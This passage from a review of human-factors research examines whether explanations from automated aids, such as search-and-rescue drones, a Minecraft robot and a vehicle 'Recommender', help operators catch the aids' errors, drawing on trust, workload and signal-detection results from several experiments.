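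When two drones reported events, most crowd workers said they had watched the video from at least one, but only about 20% had watched both. One worker was so focused on keeping two drones from colliding that they never checked the reported mist. The experts also concentrated on one event. In the version with brief explanations, all seven confirmed the real person, but only two noticed that the mist was false. One expert said the weather did not seem important enough for an alert. Ignoring the mist is reasonable when a person may need rescuing, but it leaves the false report unchallenged.

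Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend ranking explanations by how uncertain the drone is and how much damage a mistake would do. They also suggest limiting each display to four critical pieces of information, because participants correctly reported about four on average. The evidence does not fully support this limit, since the number of details people remember after a video freezes is a poor guide to how many they can use while the display is still in front of them.

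Confidence is also an incomplete way to rank detections. A drone may detect a human with 97% confidence, but that person could be a jogger rather than the missing hiker. An operator who sees only the percentage could easily mistake it for the chance that the search has succeeded. The explanation would have to include visible details, such as a red jacket, so that the operator could compare them with the hiker's description.

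Brief explanations, with the video readily available, therefore seem the safer default for an operator who is short of time. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* examines an alternative in which operators choose how much detail they get for each decision.

### Explanations always, on request or never

If explanations compete for attention, it might be better to show them only when the operator asks. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, tested this in the video game Minecraft with 60 people, mostly students. A robot searched a partly collapsed building while the participant followed its video feed and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a paper map. The participant and robot communicated by text chat. A trained researcher in the next room played the robot, following a script.

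Before each of the two 20-minute missions, the participant received a map with the robot's planned route. The robot departed from the plan whenever it met one of four blockages or four unexpected openings. The second mission was harder because a wall collapsed during the search and some victims had to be found within ten minutes.

The researchers divided participants into four groups of 15:

- **Always.** The robot explained each departure from the plan without being asked, and answered further questions.
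- **On request.** It explained only when the participant asked.
- **On request, with practice.** It behaved in the same way, but participants had started the conversation with the robot during training, which the researchers hoped would make them ask more.
- **Never.** It replied to requests for a reason with "sorry, I am unable to help you with that".

In every group, the robot still sent status updates, such as which room it would enter next. The fourth group therefore received updates without explanations, a baseline that the DroneResponse study lacked.

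The four strategies made no significant difference to the share of victims that participants marked correctly, the accuracy of their maps, their workload or their trust. Chiou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a moderate level of explanation, with the robot volunteering information, worked best. Part of their evidence is that people who always got explanations drew more accurate maps than those who had practised asking. But they did no better than people who never got explanations, and with six pairs of groups to compare, one difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

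The other evidence comes from a statistical model that related each team's results to its messages. The model counted a message as an explanation only if it answered a "why" question, so it left out most of what the robot sent unprompted in the group that always got explanations. If the published coefficients apply to simple counts, the best results came with about one answered question per mission, which is a very narrow basis for recommending a "moderate" amount. We also can't tell from the model whether the answers improved the teams' results or better participants asked more sensible questions.

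Explanations may have mattered so little because participants could see the robot's video. When the robot turned away from a pile of rubble, they usually knew why. A drone's reasons are often harder to see. For example, an operator can't tell from the video that a drone is turning back because its battery will not last.

The experiment gives better evidence about how people request information. In pilot tests, most people never asked the robot for information, so the researchers added the group with practice. Practice led to more questions, mainly about the robot's location and progress, but people who had practised asked "why" no more often than those who had not. Asking also takes more effort than reading. Chiou and colleagues count five steps for a request (working out what is missing, forming the question, sending it, watching for the reply and taking it in) and two for a message that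 arrives by itself.

Relying on requests is also a weak protection against over-trust, because operators ask for a reason when something looks odd. An operator who has not noticed that a drone is following a log instead of a person has no cause to ask, yet needs the explanation most. Giving explanations unprompted avoids this problem but interrupts the operator more often. The Minecraft experiment did not measure over-trust, because the robot never made a mistake. Explaining every departure from the plan did no detectable harm in that experiment, but there were only eight departures in 20 minutes, far fewer events than in the 90-second DroneResponse recordings.

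### A robot that explains less when time is short

Software could also decide when to leave explanations out. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, had 72 people search for victims in a simple grid world with a virtual robot called RescueBot. Each task lasted at most ten minutes. One version of the robot was silent except when it needed help. A second reported what it was doing, such as moving to an area. A third added the reason, such as that this was the closest unsearched area. An adaptive version gave most reasons only once. When less than five minutes remained, it also dropped routine messages, such as reports that it was carrying a victim to the drop-off point.

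Participants trusted all three talkative versions more than the silent one, and there was no evidence that these versions raised workload. To measure reliance, the researchers counted the victims that a participant found first and the robot later rescued. Reliance was higher with the explaining and adaptive versions than with the silent one, and the adaptive version had the highest average rank of the four. Cutting repeated reasons and routine messages therefore did not appear to reduce reliance.

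This is reliance, not over-trust, because RescueBot asked for help with victims it could not carry or identify and made no wrong rescues that a participant should have stopped. It was also slower than the human, so whether it was wise to hand it a victim depended on how the participant used the time saved.

The adaptive method may not suit drones that misread what they see. RescueBot's reasons mostly stayed the same, such as the limited range of its sensors, so a person needed to read them only once. A drone's reason for tracking a particular shape changes with every detection, so dropping it after the first time would remove the information the operator needs to catch a mistake.

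Some benefits of an explanation may also come too late for an urgent decision. *When Robots Say No* (Hunt, 2025) used a firefighting game with 38 participants in which a robot teammate declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better over time if it did. An operator who has to decide at once whether to overrule the robot would do so before trust had recovered. The study measured trust, so it doesn't show whether the reason helped people tell a justified refusal from a mistaken one.

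### Warnings without reasons

An operator has to notice that a drone needs attention before an explanation can help. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings meant to draw that attention at Aalborg University in Denmark. The analysis covers 21 people, mostly students, who supervised three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its route at an angle of 15 degrees. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already steered it back. In half of the sessions, an orange icon appeared beside the name of a drifting robot, while in the rest participants had to spot the drift on the map.

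The icon gave no reason, but it helped considerably when participants watched six robots. The median number of robots that came to a complete stop fell from two per session to none, and participants reacted about two seconds sooner, which was a third of the time they had. With three robots, they reacted about one second sooner, and the number of stops did not change significantly. Participants also found it less tiring to look for important information with the icons.

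A signal that shows only where to look can therefore help a busy operator considerably. The experiment did not compare the icon with one that also gave a reason, so it can't show whether an explanation would have added to the benefit or slowed people down.

Participants also rated the robots' automation as more capable when there were six robots, although the same program controlled them. The total number of drifts stayed the same, so each robot drifted half as often, and people may have judged the robots by how rarely each one went wrong. An operator of a large fleet could overestimate the software for the same reason while facing just as many problems overall.

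Alerts can overload operators. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search system that listed alerts from the drones and advice from a software assistant in one panel, in different colours. Operators felt pressured to respond to the many alerts and often missed important advice. If explanations appear in the same panel, operators may miss those too.

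The warnings in the Aalborg experiment were also unusually reliable, since an icon appeared whenever a robot drifted. Real software will sometimes miss a fault, and an operator who has learned to watch the icons may then miss it too (an error of omission). Researchers could measure this risk by leaving out a few warnings and counting how many of the unflagged drifting robots participants still caught.

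## Choosing which vehicle to send: the Recommender experiments

The search-and-rescue experiments provided little evidence about whether explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes, because either the machine made none or everyone saw an explanation. Shayne Loft and other psychologists at the University of Western Australia, working with Australian defence scientists, have studied this question using a single task and several hundred participants. An aid called the Recommender suggests which of two unmanned vehicles to send, and is wrong on a fixed share of missions. With a fuller explanation, participants usually accepted more of its good advice but seldom rejected more of its bad advice.

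### The task

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) describe a typical version of the task in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. The participant sees an aerial map with a search area and two vehicles, each a drone, a ground vehicle or a boat. Three numbers beside each vehicle show how long it would take to arrive, how easily outsiders could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Lower is better for all three. A separate window shows each capability's weight for the current mission, for example 45%, 45% and 10%. The right choice is the vehicle that does better on capabilities worth more than half of the total weight.

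Environmental factors complicate the comparison. Every map has four hazard symbols, such as rain or a thunderstorm, and each symbol shows which capability the hazard affects and by how much. A hazard changes a vehicle's number only if it is on that vehicle's route. A list of alerts repeats this information in words.

Based on all this, the Recommender presents the vehicle it rates higher as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Its mistakes come from omitting a hazard on a route, miscalculating a hazard's effect, or both. Participants must choose a plan within a time limit, which has ranged from 12 to 60 seconds. They then learn whether they and the Recommender were right. Most participants were students who had watched a training presentation and practised on 20 missions without the Recommender.

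The low-transparency display adds only a table, with taller rows for the capabilities that have more weight. The high-transparency display also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each capability in the table, and adds three bar graphs that show how the Recommender calculated its scores. Each bar gives a vehicle's final score. Symbols above the bar show the hazards that the Recommender counted, along with the amounts it added or subtracted. A green outline marks the better score.

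### A mission with a missing thunderstorm

In a hypothetical mission, the Recommender proposes drone 1 as Plan A and ground vehicle 2 as Plan B. A thunderstorm on the drone's route adds 14 minutes to its journey, and mud on the ground vehicle's route adds 6 to its fuel use. Two other hazards are off both routes. The Recommender accounts for the mud but not the storm.

| | Weight | Drone 1, on the graph | Drone 1, correct | Vehicle 2 | Better on the graph | Really better |
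|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to arrive | 45% | 30 | 44 | 38 | Drone 1 | Vehicle 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 45% | 50 | 50 | 42 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 2 |
| Fuel | 10% | 40 | 40 | 61 | Drone 1 | Drone 1 |

According to the graph, vehicle 1 does better on capabilities that make up 55% of the weight, so Plan A looks right. When the storm is included, vehicle 2 does better on capabilities that make up 90% of the weight, so the operator should choose Plan B.

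The high-transparency display contains enough information to catch this mistake. A careful operator can see that the storm on the drone's route has no symbol above the drone's time bar. Adding the missing 14 minutes to the drone's estimated 30 gives 44 minutes, which is longer than the ground vehicle's 38.

A participant who notices the missing symbol must still work out whether it changes the best choice. If the storm added only five minutes, the drone would arrive after 35 minutes and would still be the better choice. In several of the experiments, the researchers put a harmless error of this kind in one in ten of the missions with correct advice, so that participants could not rely on choosing Plan B whenever something was wrong with the graph.

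An operator with the low-transparency display has to work out all the scores from the map. With the high-transparency display, the operator can read the answer from the bars on most missions. On the storm mission, though, an operator who reads only the bars sees a green outline around the wrong vehicle's time and the word "better" in the table. The operator can catch the mistake only by comparing the explanation with the map.

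### More transparency, fewer mistakes caught

In 2021, Bhaskara, Loft and others published the experiment with the least favourable result. According to a summary by Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency made participants more inclined to agree with the Recommender, lowered their correct rejection rate and reduced their sensitivity.

The drop in sensitivity matters most, because being more willing to agree with the advice would not normally cause it. Tatasciore and colleagues take the drop as a sign that people don't always process the extra information well enough to check the advice.

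Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, used a similar vehicle task and directly measured how often participants verified the aid's advice. With more transparency, participants verified the advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Showing the aid's reasoning may therefore give people the impression that someone has already checked the advice.

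Later experiments with the Recommender have not repeated the drop in sensitivity, and most found that sensitivity rose. The 2021 result therefore shows that an explanation can lower sensitivity, but this is not the usual outcome. However, the later experiments did not find a clear rise in correct rejections, which had dropped earlier.

### When the aid is usually right

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether an explanation could help people avoid rejecting good advice from an aid that is often wrong and accepting bad advice from one that is nearly always right. They assigned 193 people to four groups. The Recommender gave correct advice on 65% of missions for two groups and on 90% for the other two. At each reliability level, one group had the high-transparency display and the other had a medium version, which showed the final scores and the "better" and "poorer" labels but not the calculation.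 Everyone completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds for each.

Participants also had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. They could choose Plan A with accurate information, Plan A with inaccurate information or Plan B with inaccurate information. To score a hit, they had to accept a good plan and judge the information correctly.

| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
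|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (both judgements correct) | 88% | 94% |
| Correct rejection rate, 90% reliable aid | 67% | 65% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 18.0 | 13.5 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 64.8 |

Some of the 6% rise in the hit rate probably came from participants judging the information better rather than accepting more good plans. To score a hit, a participant had to accept a good plan and also notice any harmless miscalculation in it, and the high-transparency display makes miscalculations much easier to see. Noticing them is useful in itself, since an operator who knows which number is wrong can correct it.

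Most of the gain came from the groups with the less reliable aid. Judging from the published averages, people with the medium display scored about 83% with the less reliable aid and over 90% with the more reliable one. With the high-transparency display, reliability made no significant difference to the hit rate. When the aid was often wrong, seeing the calculation seems to have helped people recognise the missions on which it was right.

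Correct rejections did not improve overall. With the high-transparency display, participants caught 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues think people examined the explanation less closely when the aid had a good record. Theories of how people monitor machines predict this, because checking is less likely to catch an error when errors are rare. This explanation also fits the finding that participants made correct decisions fastest with both the more reliable aid and the high-transparency display.

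It is less certain that transparency made people more easily misled by an aid's good record. With the medium display, reliability had no significant effect on correct rejections, but the difference in this effect between the two displays could be due to chance. The more reliable aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 of the 120 missions, and some of those errors may have been harmless, so a single decision changed a participant's correct rejection rate by at least eight percentage points. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not tell people who ignored the explanation from people who read it and misunderstood it.

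Operators miss a larger share of the more reliable aid's errors, but it makes fewer of them, so it is still safer overall. If every faulty mission produced a wrong recommendation, an operator using the high-transparency display would accept about 8.4 bad plans per 100 missions from the less reliable aid and 3.5 from the more reliable one.

People trusted the more reliable aid more, rating it 3.14 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one. The fuller explanation in the high-transparency display did not change trust significantly, so the ratings did not reflect that people using that display caught a smaller share of the more reliable aid's mistakes.

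### Competing tasks and short deadlines

Operators in the field rarely have a minute to give one proposal their full attention. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, 2023) reports an experiment in which some participants also had to handle a task that the aid did not help with. The competing task made people less accurate, and transparency did not make up for the loss.

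Time pressure had a similar effect. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. With 12 seconds, participants used the aid less accurately, caught fewer of its errors and reported a higher workload. The high-transparency display improved accuracy, trust and usability ratings, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline.

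An operator in a hurry may still do better with the fuller explanation than without it, but the explanation didn't let people decide as well in 12 seconds as in 25. Twelve seconds may simply be too short for the check. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, which had a 25-second limit, people took about 12 seconds on average to reach a correct decision with low transparency and 11 with high. Many would therefore have run out of time under a 12-second limit, and comparing the graph with the map is an easy step to skip.

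In both experiments, transparency raised sensitivity but also made participants more inclined to agree with the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the gain in sensitivity came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice. The explanation therefore did little to help busy or time-pressed operators catch mistakes, although they need that help most.

### The pooled analysis

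*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) added two experiments, with 73 and 88 participants, in which people chose how much explanation they saw on some missions. The researchers set the level on the others, which allows a direct comparison of low and high transparency. The Recommender was right 80% of the time.

In the first experiment, with 73 participants, the high-transparency display raised the hit rate from 88% to 92% and moved agreement bias from −0.30 to −0.48. Sensitivity did not change significantly. Correct rejections fell slightly, but this could easily be chance. The researchers suspected that switching between displays from mission to mission had kept participants from settling on a method for using the graphs. They also wondered whether a six-second preview of each mission had made the explanation less useful.

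In the other experiment, with 88 people, the researchers removed the preview and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. With high transparency, the hit rate rose again and decisions were faster, while correct rejections did not change. The benefit seems to have depended on practice. In the first block, people with high transparency did no better than those with low, but in the last block, those with high transparency had more hits, better sensitivity and faster decisions. Operators may therefore need some time with a new display before it helps.

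Because these results were weaker than earlier ones, the researchers combined them with four of the group's previous experiments. They gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and allowed for the possibility that the true effect differed from one to the next. These are the combined effects of high compared with low transparency:

| Outcome | Effect of high transparency |
|---|---|
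| Hit rate | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant change |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Higher |
| Agreement bias (c) | More agreement |
| Time per correct decision | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust | Higher |
| Usability | Higher |

The researchers left the time-pressure experiment out of the analysis of decision times because they had set those times themselves. They also left the 73-person experiment out of the last three rows because its participants had rated the two displays together.

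Including the two disappointing experiments was good practice, since pooling only the successful ones would have exaggerated the benefits. But all four of the earlier experiments in the pool found higher sensitivity with high transparency, so the pool cannot include the 2021 Recommender experiment in which sensitivity fell. Adding it would weaken the case for explanations, particularly on correct rejections. All six pooled experiments also used nearly the same task and came from the same group, so the analysis shows that the pattern is repeatable but not that it holds for other tasks.

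"No significant change" in correct rejections could hide a small effect, because participants see few wrong recommendations. In 50 missions with each display, an aid that is right 80% of the time makes only ten. The experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues gives a better estimate of how large the effect could be, since its 131 participants saw 25 wrong recommendations with each display. They caught 72% with low transparency and 73% with high. Given how widely individuals varied, a true rise of more than about six points or a fall of more than about four is unlikely. In the first base-defence experiment, by contrast, the fullest display raised correct rejections by 26 points.

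### Where the extra accuracy comes from

These results show the gain more exactly. They come from the 64 participants in the same experiment who did not see confidence labels. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. The counts per 100 missions and the total accuracy are calculated from the average rates.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
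| Good plans rejected (of 75) | 11.25 | 6.75 |
| Bad plans accepted (of 25) | 7 | 6.75 |
| Total accuracy | 81.75% | 86.5% |
| d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.40 |

High transparency raised total accuracy by 4.75 percentage points. About 95% of that gain (4.5 points) came from accepting more good plans, and only 0.25 points came from rejecting more bad ones.

Good plans were three times as common as bad ones, so they would have contributed most of the gain even if both rates had risen equally. If the correct rejection rate had also risen by six points, it would have added 1.5 points to total accuracy instead of 0.25. There was plenty of room for that increase, because participants still accepted more than a quarter of the bad plans.

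Correct rejections barely moved because the rise in sensitivity and the greater readiness to agree roughly cancelled out.

Agreeing more readily was not necessarily a mistake. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best value of c for an aid that is right three times in four is about −0.61 with the low-transparency display and −0.50 with the high one. By that standard, participants were too reluctant to agree with both displays, but less so with high transparency. They would count as over-trusting only if accepting a bad plan did at least 1.25 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which could easily be true in many military missions. High transparency was still the better display in this experiment, whatever the harm from each error, because participants were no less likely to accept good plans or to reject bad ones.

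### Compared with deciding alone

The practice missions, which participants completed without the Recommender, provide a rough baseline. The 64 participants without confidence labels chose the right vehicle on 84% of these missions. With the Recommender, they later chose correctly on about 82% of missions at low transparency and 86.5% at high transparency. This suggests that the Recommender improved their choices only at high transparency, although it saved time with either display. Correct decisions took 14 seconds during practice, 11.9 seconds with low transparency and 10.7 seconds with high transparency.

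More worryingly, participants scored only 72% or 73% when the Recommender was wrong. If they would have got 84% of those missions right on their own, the bad advice misled them on about one in nine, which would be automation bias in the ordinary sense, and the explanation did almost nothing to prevent it.

But missions with wrong advice are probably harder than average. The Recommender gives wrong advice when it mishandles a hazard that determines which vehicle is better, and people working alone can overlook the same hazard. Participants had also practiced very little when they chose unaided. Gegoff and colleagues did not attempt this comparison with their own participants, partly because 20 practice missions were too few. In a fair test, people would complete the same missions with and without the aid, in varied order, and researchers would compare their choices on the missions where the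 aid's advice is wrong.

### What the low-transparency display leaves open

Most of these results are comparisons with the low-transparency display, which is close to an explanation-free baseline because its taller rows only repeat weights shown as percentages elsewhere on the screen. It is also a fair baseline because participants can find every fact they need on the map. The fuller display is therefore less likely to have helped only by providing missing facts, as it might have in the base-defence experiments, though it could still have helped by doing the arithmetic for participants.

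Gegoff and colleagues' comparison is further from such a baseline. Their medium display gave the Recommender's final scores and named the better vehicle on each capability, so both groups saw much of the case for Plan A. Their finding that correct rejections did not change therefore applies only to adding the calculation.

A few experiments compare explanations with no explanation. Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier one with a simulated swarm of vehicles, in which people worked with or without transparency and with an aid that was right either 70% or 90% of the time. Transparency improved accuracy and raised trust. People accepted more advice without checking it, including wrong advice, when the aid was more reliable, and transparency did not change this.

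In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) also included a condition without transparency. They measured participants' attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. Only participants with better attention control benefited from the explanation. Average performance can therefore improve even when many operators get nothing from the display. Checking the storm mission means finding a symbol on a crowded map, holding its value in mind and noticing that it is missing from a graph, so someone who struggles to ignore distractions might just read the bars and accept Plan A.

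## Attempts to make operators check the explanation

Researchers have tried to get people to compare the Recommender's explanation with the map by labelling advice with the aid's confidence, letting participants decide when to open the explanation, warning them about misplaced trust, withholding the recommendation, and raising the stakes of a mistake. Most of these measures either changed how readily people agreed with the aid or had little effect. None has clearly made people better at telling good advice from bad, though higher stakes led them to check more often and reject more wrong advice.

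### Confidence labels

A busy operator can't check every proposal thoroughly, but confidence labels could show which ones are doubtful and most need checking. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the vehicle-selection task with 131 participants. Of these, 67 saw a label on each proposal showing whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in it.

The Recommender's confidence labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, it was highly confident on 50 and right on 45 of them. It was somewhat confident on the other 50 and right on 30. Twenty of its 25 mistakes therefore had the lower-confidence label, so a participant could have reviewed four-fifths of the mistakes by checking only the missions with that label.

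These are the results, averaged over the low- and high-transparency displays:

| | No labels | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| d′ | 1.99 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.3 | 12.0 | 10.3 |

Overall, participants who saw the labels accepted 89% of the good plans and rejected 72% of the bad ones, almost the same as those who did not. But the labels did affect individual decisions. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its bad plans and accepted fewer of its good ones than when it was highly confident. Their agreement bias differed between the two labels, but their sensitivity did not differ significantly.

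The stronger label seems to have encouraged people to relax, while the weaker label probably did little to make them more vigilant. People caught 64% of the mistakes with the stronger label. The group without labels caught 73%, almost as many as people caught with the weaker label. This comparison is rough because it involves different people, and each participant saw only ten wrong recommendations with the stronger label.

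Participants had some reason to relax. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best c is about −0.22 for the weaker label and −1.22 for the stronger one. Participants were almost exactly right with the weaker label but too reluctant to agree with the stronger one. In every 50 highly confident missions, they rejected about four good plans and three bad ones, so they chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 90% if they had accepted every plan. Their caution would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan did at least 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

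The labels also could not have helped much, since even perfect use of them would have raised total accuracy by less than two percentage points for people with this level of sensitivity. The reconnaissance robot's confidence figure was much more useful. In one mission, that number alone was enough to distinguish its wrong "safe" verdicts from its correct ones. By contrast, the Recommender was right more often than not even when it was only somewhat confident, so participants still had to find its mistakes themselves.

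Labels from software in the field might be less useful than these. The researchers decided in advance how many wrong recommendations would carry each label, then assigned the labels to missions at random. A real aid, like the reconnaissance robot, could assign high confidence to a wrong recommendation.

### Labels and explanations together

Tatasciore and colleagues thought that labels and explanations might influence each other's effects. A label could direct people to the missions that needed checking, and the graph could then help them check. But the fuller explanation had much the same effect with and without labels:

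| All 131 participants | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Every difference in this table is statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. Among the 67 people who saw labels, sensitivity rose from 1.83 to 2.13 with the fuller explanation, and correct rejections went from 72% to 73%. These people did not decide significantly faster or show significantly more trust with the fuller explanation, but the difference between them and the group without labels could be due to chance.

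The explanation would help most when the Recommender was highly confident but wrong. In those missions, participants caught 62% of the mistakes with low transparency and 67% with high transparency. The difference might be a small protective effect, but each person saw only five such missions with each display, and statistical tests did not show that transparency reduced the influence of the labels.

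### Letting people open the explanation themselves

People may read an explanation more carefully if they have asked for it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* bases this idea on theories of attention, which predict that people look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort. People who open the graph presumably intend to use it, but they may only glance at a graph that is always on the screen.

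In the first of its two experiments, 73 participants previewed the hazards and weights for each mission, rated the mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 and then chose a display, all before seeing the Recommender's advice. In the second experiment, 88 participants started every mission with the low-transparency display and the advice, and could add the fuller explanation at any time with one click.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
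|---|---|---|
| Missions on which people chose high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Participants who always chose it | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

The researchers had tried to encourage people to open the explanation by making it appear without delay and add little clutter. People probably opened it so rarely because they were reluctant to read more than seemed necessary.

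Giving people the choice did not improve their decisions compared with always showing the fuller explanation. In the first experiment, people with the choice had a hit rate of 91% and an agreement bias of −0.42, closer to the results for fixed high transparency (92% and −0.48) than to those for fixed low transparency. Sensitivity and correct rejections did not differ significantly. People who could choose therefore became more inclined to agree, like those who always saw the explanation, and showed no sign of checking it more thoroughly.

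The second experiment gave a similar result. People accepted more good advice and trusted the Recommender more when they could choose the transparency level than when it was fixed at low. They did no better than with fixed high transparency, and correct rejections again did not change. In the first experiment, having the choice also raised workload, possibly because people had to make an extra decision on every mission. The second experiment showed no such increase.

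One problem may be that people tended to open the explanation for difficult missions, although easy ones can also come with bad advice. In the first experiment, the missions on which they chose it had an average difficulty rating of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for the others. If arrival time counts for 80% of the decision, a participant needs to compare only one pair of numbers, but the Recommender may have missed a storm that changes the answer. People in this experiment also had to choose whether to see the explanation before they could notice anything odd about the advice. The second experiment removed this restriction, but correct rejections did not increase.

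It is also possible that the explanation helped on the missions where people opened it. The researchers could not test this by comparing those missions with the rest, because people tended to open it on harder missions, where they would make more mistakes anyway. A future experiment could grant a random half of the requests for an explanation and compare people's accuracy when the request was granted with their accuracy when it was refused.

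*Adaptable Automation Transparency* suggests showing participants an estimate of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on their own past performance. This could help people who misjudge their abilities. It would not solve the problem of bad advice on easy missions, because the estimate measures how likely the participant is to make a mistake, not how likely the Recommender is.

### Warnings about misplaced trust

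Software could also track how people use the aid and intervene when they seem to rely on it too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this in a vehicle task with low- and high-transparency displays. When participants' trust seemed inappropriate, they saw a message telling them to take their time and carefully check the information on the display. Other participants did the same task without these messages.

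The messages did not improve accuracy or make the fuller explanation more useful. The fuller explanation improved accuracy with or without them. It also saved time, reduced workload and raised trust and usability ratings.

A different kind of warning worked better in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020). Participants used an online simulator to fly a drone along a road and look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road or examine a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but its accuracy fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began after the sixth checkpoint. The researchers had told participants that people were right about 75% of the time on average, and an on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

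The software counted a choice as over-trust when someone chose the drone's inspection although a person would probably do better. If this happened at least twice within three checkpoints, the software warned them immediately after the latest choice. Four groups each got a different warning: a red triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or a speech balloon reading "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no warnings.

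These are the results from the tenth to the fifteenth checkpoint, all during the storm:

| | No warning | Triangle | Tone | Cartoon drone | Written message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 18 | 22 | 19 | 29 |
| Inspected the photograph themselves | 22% | 37% | 42% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct inspections | 60% | 62% | 65% | 62% | 72% |
| d′ for detecting potholes | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

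Without a warning, people mostly kept using the drone, even though they could hear the storm and see that the reliability indicator had dropped. They inspected 15% of the photographs themselves in good weather and 22% during the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. All four warned groups switched to manual inspection significantly more often once the storm began. The written message had the largest effect and was the only warning that significantly raised sensitivity (d′) compared with no warning. The differences in the share of correct inspections were not significant.

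The d′ in this experiment measures how well the person and the drone together told potholes from undamaged road. It does not show how well people told the drone's correct reports from its wrong ones. The improvement probably came from using the drone less. Manual inspections were right about 86% of the time during the storm. People who did 63% of the inspections themselves and left the rest to the drone should therefore have been right on

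0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% = 73%

of them, and the group with the written message scored 72%. The same calculation gives 58% for the group without warnings, which scored 60%. Moving work from the drone to the person accounts for practically the whole difference.

That result is still useful because relying on the drone less was the right response to the storm. It may also explain why the message in the vehicle task did not help. In the pothole task, manual inspection was better at every checkpoint during the storm, so participants only had to rely on the drone less in general. The vehicle-selection aids in this line of research are usually right, so relying on them less means rejecting more good plans. An instruction to check carefully doesn't show participants which plan is bad or what is wrong with it.

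Okamura and Yamada think the written message worked best because it referred to the participant's choice, whereas the other warnings only called for caution. But no group saw the same message just once, when the storm began, so the experiment can't show whether monitoring people for over-trust was necessary or whether a plain weather warning would have worked as well.

The result also excludes 78 of the 194 participants, because they steered the drone away from the road and ran out of time. The software could detect over-trust only because the researchers had set the drone's accuracy and assumed that people would outperform it in the storm. An aid in the field would have to detect when its own accuracy had fallen below the operator's. This may be possible when fog or rain blurs the camera, but it is much harder when the aid has missed a single hazard.

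### Leaving out the recommendation

Another way to stop people from following bad advice is to give them the information without any advice. *Deciphering automation transparency* reports an experiment with 142 students who chose between two vehicles on 120 missions. The computer recommended a vehicle on half the missions and was right 82.5% of the time.

One group saw only the map and the basic numbers. A second also saw bar graphs of the computer's final scores, and a third saw how it had calculated them. After each choice, people in the second and third groups had three seconds to say whether the computer's information was accurate. The researchers expected them to examine the graphs more closely when there was no recommendation to rely on.

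Participants were slightly more likely to judge the information correctly without a recommendation (94% of missions) than with one (93%), a statistically significant difference. However, without a recommendation they chose the right vehicle less often, on 85% of missions instead of 89%, and took about a second longer to make correct decisions.

The effect of the graphs is harder to interpret. When the computer gave a recommendation, people with graphs chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions, compared with roughly 85% for people without them. Without a recommendation, the figures were 86% and roughly 83%. Only the first difference was statistically significant. The figures for people without graphs are calculated from rounded averages and could be off by two or three points.

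This is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the information helps only alongside a recommendation. That conclusion requires the first gain to be larger than the second, and a test found no significant difference between them. The information may help in both cases, and the experiment may have been too small to detect the smaller gain. The result is still evidence against the researchers' original idea that the information would be more useful without a recommendation.

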